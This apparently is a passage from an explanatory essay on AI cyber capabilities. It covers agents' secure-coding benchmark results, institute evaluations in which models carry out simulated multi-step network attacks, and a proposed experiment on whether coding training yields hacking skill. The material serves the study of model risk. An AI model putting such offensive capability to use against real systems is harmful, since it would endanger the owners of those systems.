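Even when told what kind of mistake to avoid, the agent made that mistake in almost three-quarters of its working features. In the earlier formula, naming the weakness should bring the chance that the agent tries to avoid it close to 1, so most of the remaining failures should be cases where it tried and failed. The extra help made some insecure features secure, but some that had been secure stopped working, perhaps because the agent focused on the danger and neglected the rest of the request.

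Having the agent pick kinds of weakness from a list worked about as well as telling it which ones applied, although it picked poorly. It chose about seven per task, when the average task had one, and still missed a third of the right ones in the tasks it solved securely. Checklists did not help human code reviewers either.

The surrounding code also affects how securely an agent codes. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, agents wrote less secure back-end code alongside insecure code than they did from scratch, and more secure code alongside secure code. On C and C++ tasks, every agent, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote less secure code in insecure surroundings than in secure ones. People also copy from their surroundings, but here the model and the task stayed the same, so how securely an agent codes by default depends partly on the example it follows.

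### Whether hacking ability lags behind

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers tests that the institute ran around the model's announcement in April 2026. On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time. The institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploration to full control, and estimated it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

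Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate from 7 to 65 per cent. The simulation was also easier than a real attack, because nobody was defending the network and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. The institute therefore says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. In a second simulation, of industrial equipment, the model got stuck in the office systems and never reached the industrial part.

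In May, Schneier on Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) cited the institute's finding that GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, was comparable to Mythos Preview. The post adds that a smaller and cheaper model did as well in another analysis, but needed more scaffolding from the person using it. Scaffolding is the instructions and tools that a person builds around a model. When it determines which part of a program the model examines, the result partly measures the person's skill.

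The institute also estimates the longest task a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human specialist would need. Yellow's *How Claude Mythos And GPT-5.5 Quietly Rewrote The Math On Cyber Defense* reports that the estimated doubling time for this task length fell from eight months in November 2025 to about five months early in 2026, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the faster trend. At a doubling every eight months, task length grows about 2.8 times a year, compared with about 5.3 times at a doubling every five months.

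AI hacking ability has improved fast over the same years as coding ability, so it does not look like a skill that stays undeveloped until someone trains it. This growth is still compatible with the human analogy if companies were also training their models on security, because the analogy implies only that coding practice alone won't raise hacking ability much.

### What the companies say about training

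Reports differ in how they repeat Anthropic's statement that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* keeps the qualification. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* makes the stronger claim that Anthropic did not train the model "on security-related tasks". Anthropic's wording leaves open the possibility that the coding tasks included some security exercises.

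Other results make Anthropic's account plausible. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) describes a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks, not only security ones. Digital Watch reports a 16.6-point lead for Mythos Preview on one of them, Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests how well a model administers computers by typed commands. Network attackers spend much of their time typing commands on unfamiliar machines, so this general skill should carry over directly to hacking.

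By contrast, OpenAI calls GPT-5.3-Codex the first model it trained directly to identify software vulnerabilities, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster ‘Agentic’ Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work*. According to the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI treats the model as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability, but only as a precaution, since it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

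The institute ran both kinds of model through its simulated attack. Mythos Preview completed the most steps on average and Opus 4.6 came second, ahead of GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had trained to find flaws. If direct training were the main source of hacking ability, the order should have been different. This is only weak evidence, because the models differ in size and many other ways, and finding a flaw in source code is a small part of taking over a network.

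It is even harder to tell where GPT-5.5 fits. If OpenAI kept training its models to find vulnerabilities, then the institute was comparing a model that had this training with one that supposedly did not, and it found them about equal. In that case, either the training adds little at this level, or Anthropic's model had more relevant practice than "not explicitly" suggests.

### Why undisclosed training hides the answer

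Suppose that hacking ability depends on coding skill *C* and on the amount of security training *T*:

hacking = *b* · *C* + *c* · *T*.

The untrained claim, that coding skill brings hacking ability by itself, means that *b* is large. An outsider can measure hacking and coding ability, but not security training, *T*. At one hypothetical company, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, so security training adds nothing to hacking ability, while at another, *b* = 0.2 and *c* = 8, so security training produces most of it.

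| Model generation | Coding skill | Security training | Hacking, first company | Hacking, second company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| 4, without security training | 40 | 0 | 40 | 8 |

For three generations, the companies look the same from outside because coding training and security training increase together. The difference shows only when a company stops the security training while coding ability keeps improving. If the companies always increased both, readers can't distinguish them on a chart of hacking ability against coding ability, however many models it includes.

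This also makes the prediction about hacking too easy to defend. When a model hacks well, defenders of the prediction can say the company must have trained it to hack, and if the company denies this, they can question what the denial covers. The institute's evaluations can't settle that argument, because they measure what a model can do, not how it learned to do it.

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says it trained without security tasks, is the closest match to the fourth row of the table. If the second company's numbers were right, Opus 5's ability to find vulnerabilities should have fallen sharply, but it stayed close to that of the more powerful Mythos 5.

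### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A company could settle much of this by making several copies of one model and giving each a different further training of the same length:

| Further training | What a comparison would show |
|---|---|
| None | The starting level |
| Mathematics and other reasoning | How much general improvement adds |
| Coding, without any security tasks | How much coding adds beyond general improvement |
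| Coding, with a tenth of the tasks replaced by attacks on practice systems | How much direct practice adds |

The researchers would then test every copy on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in software written after the training data ended, so that no copy could have seen the answers in training. If the copy trained on coding without security hacked much better than the one trained on mathematics, that would support the claim that learning to code brings hacking skill without security training. If the two did equally well and only hacking practice helped, that would strongly support the human analogy.

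Much depends on what counts as a security task. Attack exercises are easy to remove, but fixes for ordinary bugs may include fixes for vulnerabilities that nobody labelled. The researchers could train further copies with increasingly strict filters. If hacking ability fell steadily as the filter tightened, then models described as "not explicitly trained" in hacking would have had a lot of accidental practice.

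The tests would need about 350 attempts with each copy to reliably tell a success rate of 30 per cent from one of 40 per cent. Training also involves chance, so the researchers would want at least two copies of each kind. They should test each copy several times during training, in case coding mainly makes a model learn hacking faster.

Outsiders could run a small version of the experiment with a model that anyone is allowed to download and modify. Such a model has already read a great deal about security, so the experiment would test the claim about models that haven't been trained to hack, not the claim about models that have never been exposed to security material. A weak model might fail at every target after every kind of training, which would show nothing, so the researchers would need to include some targets that the copy given no extra training can occasionally break into.

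### One model with two different scores

GPT-5.5 wrote working and secure code in at most 24 per cent of Endor Labs' tasks, although the instructions asked it to follow good security practice. The AI Security Institute found the same model about as good as Mythos Preview at hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.1 per cent on Endor Labs' tasks but, as of November 2026, 76.3 per cent on Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which tests finding and repairing security flaws. So one model can write insecure code by default and still be very good at finding flaws.

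The tasks behind the 20 and 76 per cent figures differ in difficulty, and the benchmarks count success differently, so the gap between the figures does not measure the gap between the two skills. A fairer comparison tests both skills on the same code. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports that models can identify vulnerabilities in their own code and in code from other models. In one case, a model wrote an insecure program and included a comment warning that this was highly insecure in a real application. The model could recognise the flaw, but nothing in the request made it avoid it.

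The same level of skill can also produce very different scores on tests of writing safe code and finding flaws. Suppose a model has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding any one weakness when writing code, and the same chance of spotting it when checking code. The programs in BaxBench each had 3.3 kinds of weakness to avoid on average, so the model would write a fully safe program about 48 per cent of the time (0.8^3.3), which is close to what the researchers found. If the same model searched a program containing three flaws, it would have a more than 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.2³) of finding at least one.

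This can't explain the SusVibes results, because the average task there involves only one kind of weakness. The clearer feedback attackers get probably matters more in that case. Zhao and colleagues' tasks also come from places where a human developer had already made a mistake, so they are presumably harder than average.

GPT-5.5 attacks about as well as any model of its time but often builds insecure software. The human analogy predicted the opposite, that models would be capable builders who can't attack. People show a milder version of GPT-5.5's pattern, as when some teams in the smart-home contest tested their rivals' programs more thoroughly than their own.

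A low secure-coding score is therefore no reason to expect a model to be weak at hacking. GPT-5.5 scored 24 per cent on secure coding, and a forecast based on that score would have badly underestimated its hacking ability. The two abilities are still related, though. GPT-5.5 also had the highest secure-coding score on Endor Labs' table in spring 2026, so the same general improvements may be raising both abilities, from very different levels.

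If models find flaws better than they avoid them, an obvious remedy is to have a model check code after writing it. OpenAI already sells a similar service, Codex Security. OpenAI's *Daybreak* says that the service has scanned more than 30 million code changes in over 30,000 projects. It also says that human reviewers have marked more than 70,000 of the findings as fixed, and that the company has automatically judged over 500,000 others to be fixed. These are the company's own figures, and they don't include how many findings were false alarms.

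*LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) argues that there is every reason to expect models to find flaws in machine-written code as well as they do in human code. But it also cites work by Yan and colleagues in which models using security tools repaired vulnerabilities inconsistently and sometimes introduced new problems.
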